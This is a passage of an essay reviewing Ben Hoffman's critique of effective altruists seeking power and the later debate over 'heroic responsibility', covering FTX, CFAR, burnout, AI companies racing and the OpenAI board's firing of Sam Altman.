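Benevolent people might try to avoid fighting each other by agreeing to seek power together. Hoffman expected this to fail because they would need a way to recognise one another, and anyone can claim to want power for the greater good. He called such claims shibboleths, meaning phrases or labels that mark someone as a member but are easy to imitate. He had often heard effective altruists respond to an organisation doing important work by proposing to "get an EA in the organization" instead of talking to the people already there. He also pointed to the later Roman emperors, who divided the empire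 between two rulers. The two were often close relatives, but their halves acted as rivals as often as allies.

His most disputed example was Gleb Tsipursky, who promoted effective giving through the organisation Intentional Insights. In Hoffman's account, Tsipursky copied the movement's language without adding much value, misrepresented his work and its success, and tried to get resources from the movement. Hoffman thought its members took a long time to notice because they judged people by labels rather than conduct.

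One reader challenged this account, recalling that people on LessWrong had widely mistrusted Tsipursky and pointed out specific misbehaviour from very early on. Hoffman answered that the movement had still accepted Tsipursky at its most recent large conference, where he tried to raise funds. Several people had told Hoffman afterwards about similar experiences with Tsipursky, but none of them had made the pattern widely known. Another reader saw no evidence that Tsipursky had tried to extract resources, and thought much of his more contentious work was meant to bring effective giving to a wider public. This reader called the published complaints a "laundry list" that did not establish a pattern of deception.

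On Hoffman's blog, a third reader accepted that the movement had handled the case badly but blamed its members' reluctance to accuse anyone. The reader said they forgave people, assumed misunderstandings and tried to settle problems in private. Hoffman agreed that this happened, but he thought people wanted proof that someone was bad at heart before they would enforce a standard of conduct. He also thought that those who take beliefs seriously tend to trust labels too.

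The third reader's explanation fits the reported facts better, whoever was right about Tsipursky. People had become suspicious early, so his use of the right words had not fooled them, but they had failed to tell each other. A movement can have that problem without seeking control of anything, although a pact among strangers to share power would make the problem more dangerous.

### What Hoffman wanted instead

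Hoffman wanted a moral theory that still considered consequences and the difference between helping one person and helping a thousand, but that also met two further requirements. The first is that it should take account of other people who reason morally, so that we "shouldn't be sad to learn that others reason the way we do." The two-step plan fails this requirement because each additional person who adopts it is another rival.

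A commenter thought this an exaggeration, since act consequentialists are glad to meet others they can cooperate with. That is true when they agree about the facts, but it is less clear for Alice and Bob, who could both be sincere act consequentialists and still each think the other's money would do more good elsewhere.

Hoffman called his second requirement "graceful degradation", an engineering term for a system that keeps partly working when parts of it fail. The theory has to work even if not everyone follows it, and must not leave its followers vulnerable to anyone who claims to be one of them. It should also help people who follow it imperfectly.

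Hoffman developed part of this in a separate post about promises, *The Quaker and the Parselmouth*, which contrasts Quakers, whose word can be relied on, with Actors, whose word cannot. He thought that if you make a promise to someone you take for a Quaker, then learn that they regularly break their own promises, you could reasonably back out if the agreement now looks terrible, because you made it on the basis of false assurances. This applies even if they haven't broken a promise to you and you aren't retaliating. It protects honest people from fraud, but it also gives a way out to anyone too quick to decide that the other party is dishonest.

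Hoffman recommended modest habits. When people asked him where to give, he was happy to talk, but he usually only introduced them to others or coached them in how to think about the decision. He wrote that doing more would destroy information. He also mentioned the writer Venkatesh Rao's advice to minimise one's measurable impact on the world, which he did not think was right but considered "probably a good corrective."

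Hoffman's fullest example was Charlie, a friend of his mother's who ran a soup kitchen. *Humble Charlie* reports that the kitchen took donations only by paper cheque, because it got enough money that way and did not want to pile up more than it could use. Charlie thought it bad for donors to support a charity they had not visited. He passed surplus money to other charities, mostly ones he knew well, and asked Hoffman not to name the kitchen in case other charities flooded him with requests. Hoffman at first suspected Charlie was naive, but then decided he understood something most people miss, that a donation is a cost to somebody and should not be an end in itself.

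A commenter replied that the money was equally useful to Charlie whether or not the donor was well informed, and that Charlie reduced the effort spent judging charities by attracting only people who could easily judge his. Hoffman accepted part of this. The example also depends on Charlie having enough money. A charity that hands out mosquito nets on another continent can't ask its donors to visit, and if it still needs money, refusing online donations would harm the people it serves.

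Hoffman called the essay only a summary, did not expect it to persuade many people by itself, and acknowledged that he had no theory that met his requirements. Until someone found one, he wanted people to stop using doubtful moral reasoning to excuse destructive behaviour. He thought the right response to a clever argument for such behaviour was "we don't know if your clever argument is valid."

### The reply from rule consequentialism

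A reader of Hoffman's blog replied that the theory he wanted already existed in rule consequentialism, which judges rules rather than single acts by their consequences and "pretty much directly answers" the problems about cooperation. A rule telling everyone who means well to seize control would cause many fights, so it would not be among the best rules.

The same reader doubted that anyone needed to change theories, since act consequentialists can count the harm done by conflict, follow rules of thumb, make bad behaviour damage a person's reputation, or rely on loyalty to the effective altruism brand. The reader thought loyalty was the best remedy, but that it weakened a little whenever someone called the movement's problems structural. The reader had also seen no significant problem with how effective altruists treated each other's values.

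Hoffman called rule consequentialism promising and wished that people would work out how to apply it to real decisions. Instead, he saw elaborate but "badly incomplete" act-utilitarian calculation around him. If this familiar theory can meet the first requirement, the movement needs practice in using it rather than a new theory. The second requirement is harder to meet, because rules that work well when nearly everyone follows them can leave a few honest people open to exploitation by everyone else. Defenders of rule consequentialism would have to add rules for dealing with people who cheat, which is roughly what Hoffman attempted for promises.

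### Later posts

In *Totalitarian ethical systems*, a later dialogue with a friend, Hoffman took up the idea that everyone must judge from one shared standpoint. He pointed out that there is no central decision-maker who has to add up all the good and bad in the world. There are many decision-makers with different abilities, and they can pool money, hire specialists such as GiveWell, or bargain. Only complete central planning needs a single measure of value, so someone who proposes such a measure is, to some extent, proposing a planner. Hoffman thought this should worry us if the proposer is likely to be on the planning committee. By then he no longer called himself an effective altruist, though he still shared the movement's stated aims.

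Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *[Link] Totalitarian ethical systems* that effective altruists do not compare causes on a single measure, and that totalitarian governments had not needed one. A commenter who had worked at GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project for a year agreed that GiveWell did not score its recommendations that way, but remembered four paintings of GiveWell's core values on the office wall, one titled "Utilitarianism". The reply was that a moral theory and a method for comparing causes need not use the same measure. That seems right, and a painting is weak evidence of how an organisation makes decisions.

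In another dialogue, *Should Effective Altruism be at war with North Korea?*, Hoffman argued that supposedly neutral expert analysis often frames a question in a way any outsider would see as taking sides. If so, the shared standpoint may belong to one party. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) also argued that the Open Philanthropy Project gave OpenAI its endorsement as well as $30 million in exchange for a board seat.

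In January 2025, Hoffman posted "Oppression and production are competing explanations for wealth inequality" on LessWrong as Benquo. The post questions an assumption behind much large-scale philanthropy. Many analyses assume that property tends to end up with the people who use it most productively. Hoffman wanted donors to treat this as a hypothesis and ask what would show it to be false, because if rich people are not the best users of their wealth, inequality looks more like the result of a conflict.

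He also wrote about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to make a fortune and give it away, which looks much like the two-step plan. Hoffman, though, emphasized the system around Bankman-Fried. He wrote that FTX had defrauded its users, but that investigating only its nominal head would let off the people responsible for that system. He believed Bankman-Fried had meant well within it.

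Hoffman does not retract the distinction he drew in October 2017 in any of these posts. He accepted wide influence but objected to reducing other people's agency. In the same exchange, he approved of persuading people through honest argument and of making a message easier to understand. He saw recruiting people by means unrelated to truth as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what another loses. He thought it deserved some effort, but that people should look for ways to reduce the amount. Persuading people of falsehoods was worse, in his view, because it also damages shared knowledge.

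One reader concluded from this that Hoffman did not oppose heroic responsibility. The reader endorsed persuading people only of what is true, but was less sure about a lie that would save the world. The reader wrote that such exceptions were dangerous, but "maybe sometimes the right thing to do anyway."

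## The dispute over heroic responsibility from 2021 to 2026

Around 2021, a LessWrong user called Multicore filed "Against responsibility" under the topic label "Heroic Responsibility". The label's edit log gives only rough dates, but Multicore's entry is between entries for posts published in January and October of that year.

The label covers posts on the subject whatever their position. It includes Yudkowsky's chapter and Swimmer963's doubts about it, so Multicore was not necessarily claiming that Hoffman had Harry's speech in mind. The tag page's definition of *heroic responsibility* can also apply to a single job, whereas Hoffman attacked the belief that every job is yours. Someone can accept no excuses about one project and still leave the rest of the world to other people.

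### Heroic responsibility at CFAR

In November 2021 the LessWrong user ChristianKl described the essay as a critique of heroic responsibility while discussing the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR had failed to recognise that a man in its circle was harmful. It regarded this as a mistake and responded with new procedures. ChristianKl thought it should have examined what its staff believed about responsibility, because they seemed to hold two incompatible views: that organisers must keep attendees safe, and that everyone is responsible for themselves, which is a common view in personal development circles.

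ChristianKl thought heroic responsibility could make this worse. Yudkowsky had written that people who study rationality need something to protect. If that something is the whole world, threatened by AI, then on a utilitarian view the well-being of a few workshop participants counts for almost nothing unless it affects their work. Someone who feels responsible for everything may therefore neglect the people in their care.

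He described Hoffman's essay as mainly about how heroic responsibility goes beyond what is reasonable and why a new moral theory is needed. The essay does argue for a new moral theory, but it never uses the phrase "heroic responsibility", so that part of his description is an inference. The inference is fair for people who apply Harry's standard to the whole world, but not for people who apply it to one task.

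ChristianKl drew on a part of the essay that has little to do with either idea, Hoffman's remark that effective altruists recognise one another by signs that are easy to imitate. He suggested that meaningful standards of behaviour might have exposed the man at CFAR earlier. CFAR's handbook had a rule that readers should assume good faith unless they had clear and specific evidence against it. ChristianKl thought this rule would have protected the man, who was not obviously malicious. A group can make the mistake of trusting such a person whatever its members believe about saving the world.

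ChristianKl used "Against responsibility" to argue that CFAR's staff should feel more responsible. This is consistent with the essay's case against taking charge of the world's outcomes, because an organiser's duty to the people at a workshop is limited, like a lifeguard's. His complaint that CFAR had ignored the essay is weaker, since staff could have read its discussion of charity and control without seeing a lesson for workshop safety.

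### What the belief can do to a person

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collected resources for people distressed by the risks of AI. A commenter who had worked on those risks wrote that believing in heroic responsibility had led them to conclude that they must have evil intentions and be partly demonic, because horrible things kept happening in the world.

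The commenter later explained that if you are responsible for everything, you are responsible for everything bad, which is far more than any dictator has to answer for. No ordinary person could be guilty of that much, so you start to think in terms of God or Satan. The commenter thought this conclusion was insane because it followed from an insane premise.

The commenter also argued, citing Hoffman's essay, that someone with this mindset will tend to feel at fault for other people's actions whenever they might have changed them through psychological manipulation. The commenter had greatly overestimated their control over others, and had feared that blog posts criticising the LessWrong community might lead to the destruction of the world. Unlike the people in Hoffman's essay, who sought control, the commenter blamed themselves for failing to exert control they never had.

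This is one person's account, and the commenter said that personality probably played a part. They also thought very few people take heroic responsibility literally enough for this to happen. But another reader explained why the inference is tempting. If you treat every event as something you should have tried to influence, then one condition for any disaster is that you didn't prevent it. If you also refuse all excuses, you can't answer that you were unable to prevent it.

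A defender distinguished causing a problem from taking responsibility for it. When heavy rain threatened their team's property in Berkeley, someone had to step forward and prevent water damage, though nobody on the team had caused the rain. The defender thought people could take responsibility for preventing human extinction in the same way, without believing they would have caused it. The defender said that on a team, taking responsibility for a goal means that one person works to achieve it, gets most of the credit or shame, and is the person to ask or complain to.

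This is a sensible way to run a team, but it is much closer to Hermione's idea of responsibility than to Harry's. A contact person is useful because everyone else can stop worrying about the problem, and the arrangement works only if different people take on different problems.

Other writers reached similar conclusions from their own experience. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore described being angry with herself for not persuading more people to stop building superintelligence. She wrote that the feeling resembled compassion and duty but was "a delusion of omnipotence." *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as "delusional" the belief that there must be some way to fix the danger from AI single-handedly, which it also calls heroic responsibility. Its author still works to reduce the danger, hoping to contribute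 a small part.

In *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo stressed that a group can be "the adults in the room" without each member feeling responsible for the world. He thought effective altruists had not played that role during the covid pandemic, because they would have made much more difference if they had, but that they had come closer than almost any other group.

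### A call for more of it after FTX

Some effective altruists thought the movement had become too cautious after the collapse of FTX. One of them gave a talk at a retreat for university group organisers and later posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The speaker quoted Harry's speech to Hermione and said the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility.

The speaker began with how badly things were going. People kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, and by the estimates the speaker used, between 300 and 1,000 people work on AI for each person working on its safety. The speaker doubted that slightly larger donations and a few dozen more safety researchers would change this. Effective altruists asked people for 10% of their income but hardly ever asked what would make someone want to give 90%. They worried about doing things wrong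 but too little about what they failed to do.

The speaker said that the people behind FTX had acted recklessly and very unethically and had done unbelievable damage. But the speaker also thought they had shown an ambition and urgency that the movement had since abandoned along with the misconduct. The speaker proposed heroic responsibility with limits, including non-violence and hard constraints on what anyone may do for the greater good.

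The second half of the talk was about guilt. When the speaker first encountered effective altruism, they sometimes compared themselves to a serial killer because of the lives they could have saved by working harder. They took up meditation and tried to act out of generosity and gratitude, but did not decide that they were responsible for less. An organiser who discussed the talk with a local group doubted that this approach would work for everyone, having meditated for years without much change. The organiser expected heroic responsibility to cause burnout and put newcomers off if people did not enjoy it. The organiser valued it as a personal ideal, but was less convinced that the movement should promote it and quite unconvinced that society should.

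FTX is a poor test of the speaker's proposal. The proposal works only if people can be ambitious without misconduct, whereas Hoffman's argument suggests that ambition tends to lead to misconduct. FTX's collapse fits both views, and nobody in the exchange showed that its leaders had thought in terms of heroic responsibility.

### One hundred people and one problem

The main reply to the talk came from a commenter who often adopted heroic responsibility but didn't want to encourage it in others, because its record seemed quite bad even without counting FTX. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The commenter also expected many of the people who try to solve the whole problem to make things worse.

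The figures are illustrative. They assume that someone who attempts everything achieves a hundredth as much as someone who attempts a part. If each person managed 0.5% instead, half the problem would be solved. But people who specialise do usually get more done, and 100 people working on everything will repeat much of each other's work. Unlike Hoffman's objection to the two-step plan, this argument doesn't depend on rivalry, since the 100 people want the same thing and still fail.

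The first half of the comparison has its own assumption, that someone has divided the problem into 100 parts and noticed if nobody took one of them. Defenders of heroic responsibility usually have this work in mind.

The commenter listed other ways the mindset goes wrong. People leave useful jobs because they can't see how the job will solve everything. They skip steps that turn out to matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. They also talk themselves into unlikely projects, saying that even a 1% chance of success would justify the project when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. If a project costs a thousandth of what success would be worth, a 1% chance returns ten times the cost on average, but a 0.0001% chance returns a thousandth of it.

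The commenter granted that people with good enough judgement would avoid all these mistakes, but argued that most people's judgement isn't that good, so they would do better to lean towards doing things the normal way.

The speaker first made a large concession. They liked Harry's speech but did not identify with the idea that everything is their fault, and they saw responsibility mainly as a tool for coordinating people. They tried to do whatever would help most, even when it wasn't their job, while cooperating with others and avoiding unilateral action. This position keeps Harry's refusal to stop at the limits of a role but drops the blame, as some of the novel's readers had suggested years before.

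The speaker then argued that taking too little responsibility has done far more harm than taking too much. Billionaires who could reduce poverty don't, and most wealthy people never question ordinary habits such as eating meat. This harm is harder to see because it comes from what people fail to do. The speaker had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything. The speaker thought the disagreement depended on how well things will go by default and how easy it is to do good rather than harm, and was pessimistic about the first but fairly optimistic about the second.

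The argument about omissions shows that many people do too little, but it doesn't show that heroic responsibility would fix this, since a billionaire could give away a fortune out of an ordinary sense of duty. The commenter replied that the warning was meant only for effective altruists, and that it would be good if the wider world thought more like them. The speaker called this a fair point, but suspected that most effective altruists don't give much priority to impact when choosing jobs or donations. By the end they disagreed mainly about how many effective altruists do too little and how many try to do too much, and neither had figures.

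Another reader pointed out that people who had done enormous good, such as those who eradicated smallpox, mostly worked persistently and alongside many others. The speaker agreed that this often works but gave an example of bolder action: Oskar Schindler, who bribed Nazi officials to save more than 1,000 Jews.

In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech for a winter gathering of the LessWrong community, Skyler Crossman discussed a line from a novel that members like to quote, "Somebody has to and no one else will." Crossman admired the attitude but asked listeners to question both halves of the line. Crossman thought that often nobody has to act, for example when the problem is a badly organised book review, and that often somebody else will. Crossman mentioned volunteers who had deliberately caught dysentery for a medical trial, and thought others would have come forward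 if those people had declined.

The second question, about what other people would have done anyway, corrects the mistake Carl and Denise made with their matched donations. The speech doesn't mention Hoffman, and Crossman said it would be sad if the speech turned anyone away from heroic responsibility.

### A method that works for any goal

In November 2025 a LessWrong writer called johnswentworth posted a new explanation of *heroic responsibility*, and a commenter gave an office example. Someone in a company's legal department notices that every department is passing a task to the next. It isn't their job either, but the chief executive is busy, so they tell each department head that somebody must decide who will do it. This person supplies what the 100 specialists lacked by getting the task assigned instead of taking it over.

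The same reader gave the example of E. D. Morel, who was working for a shipping company in the 1890s when he noticed that it was carrying guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. It wasn't his job to investigate, but he did, and then campaigned against the atrocities he uncovered. The reader also warned against taking responsibility for everything, or acting as if nobody else could. Another reader doubted that employers would welcome such initiative, since an employee who looks into how things really work may uncover fraud by someone powerful.

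Five days after that post, a user called Dumbledore's Army published *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025). The author pointed out that villains don't wait for permission either. Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden could each have decided that leading a national movement wasn't his job. Some people do whatever it takes to get houses built, and others to block them. The author concluded that you should consider whether a goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it.

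The advice is sound but solves only part of the problem. Bin Laden had presumably considered whether his goal was right and decided it was. The housing example is closer to Hoffman's worry about strategies that set people with different goals against one another. Both sides may have thought carefully, but each side's extra effort still cancels some of the other's. A reader defended the attitude on different grounds, saying that people who follow through on their beliefs show moral strength even when the beliefs are mistaken. That strength may deserve respect, but it is no reason to want more people to act that way.

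### AI companies and their boards

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought heroic responsibility had already done serious damage. Another user had argued that if many people apply it to their own values, a few with destructive values can ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Wei Dai extended this to people with biased beliefs, which is nearly everyone. He thought heroic responsibility, or a similar idea that didn't come from Yudkowsky, was contributing to the race among AI companies to build superintelligence. In his view, the companies were forcing an enormous change on humanity without its consent, each believing or claiming that it was trying to save the world.

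His second example was OpenAI, whose board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back in the job within days. Wei Dai argued that heroic responsibility would seem to justify or even oblige Altman to fight back if he believed the board was interfering with his mission. Societies limit the damage that biased people can do through informed consent, boards, courts and the separation of powers. Someone who accepts no excuses can't accept "the board decided against it" as an excuse. People who admire that attitude lose the moral standing to criticise those who override a board.

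Neither example shows that the idea caused what happened. Companies also race for money and prestige, and chief executives with no interest in moral philosophy also resist being fired. Wei Dai's phrase "something equivalent" makes his claim hard to refute, because it covers anyone who believes their own success will save the world. A simpler explanation is the early plan to build a friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one, which Wei Dai listed in another discussion among Yudkowsky's lasting influences on AI safety. The plan gives people a reason to race whether or not they think everything is their fault. Yudkowsky has since tried to turn people against that plan.

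One defender replied that most powerful people aren't taking heroic responsibility. In the defender's opinion, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, intend to gain global power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility for the world, and Altman in particular wants power first. The defender had a weak impression that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less drawn to power, and thought responsibility had historically come closer to being Elon Musk's main motive. The defender was guessing at these motives from outside.

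The defender also gave signs for telling the two motives apart. People moved by responsibility turn down money and prestige and stay with a problem long after others give up, while people who want power change causes with the fashion and take credit they haven't earned. The defender added that some kinds of power corrupt people more than others. Many people have reasons to manipulate a billionaire, whose money can be used for almost anything, while an engineer who oversees a missile warning system controls one specific thing. On this view, a responsible person will often look like James Watt, who improved the steam engine without holding political power.

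Wei Dai asked whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people anyway. The defender didn't believe that power corrupts most people. But the signs take years to appear, and a board has to decide before then. They also don't address Hoffman's argument, which was about people with sincere motives.

Another reader argued that anyone who uses heroic responsibility to excuse underhand tactics has misunderstood it. Yudkowsky has written that people must keep to certain moral rules even when the stakes are enormous and breaking them seems likely to help. On this reading, you must win without breaking those rules or fooling yourself. Altman was entitled to fight the board by legal and ethical means, as any founder might, and the board was entitled to fight back.

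This is probably fair to Yudkowsky, but it is a weaker defence of the idea as people usually meet it. Harry's speech doesn't list things you may not do, so a reader who knows only the speech has to find the moral limits elsewhere.

In a third reply, a reader proposed adding a limit to the idea itself, based on the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, so it happens too often. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. The reader suggested a rule against doing things that some notable group would consider very harmful overall, but admitted that the rule might be too subtle in practice.

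Wei Dai thought the repair was untested and quite risky, because it relies on the same biased individuals to restrain themselves. He thought it irresponsible to spread an idea that weakens existing institutions until someone shows that the repair works better than they do. The reader doubted that those institutions made much difference for AI. The failure of OpenAI's board to remove Altman could support either view. It suggests that boards are weak, but people who already think so have less reason to obey them.

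Someone else objected that bad people will ignore any warning, so good people gain nothing by heeding it. Wei Dai answered that he was not trying to warn bad people, but wanted the community to stop promoting the idea and perhaps to argue against it. Another reader replied in the voice of a hero who must personally stop all the other would-be heroes before they doom everyone.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made a claim closer to Hoffman's second step, though he didn't cite Hoffman. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that AI safety and effective altruism "likely created their own enemies" by focusing so heavily on gaining influence and power. He asked why hostile political groups attacked effective altruists but rarely people working on AI ethics, and why SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, caused so much controversy when more burdensome bills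 got little attention.

Shah's critics compared the situation to politics, where opponents attack whoever threatens to beat them. Shah replied that this assumes a conflict already exists, when the question is how it began. Hoffman would have expected the same pattern, in which people who see someone gathering power start defending their own. But the opponents may have thought that SB 1047 would cost them more than the other bills. Shah said he was offering his best guess, without private information. He did not consider seeking influence wrong in itself and said he does it too, but he thought the movement was naive about how to do it.
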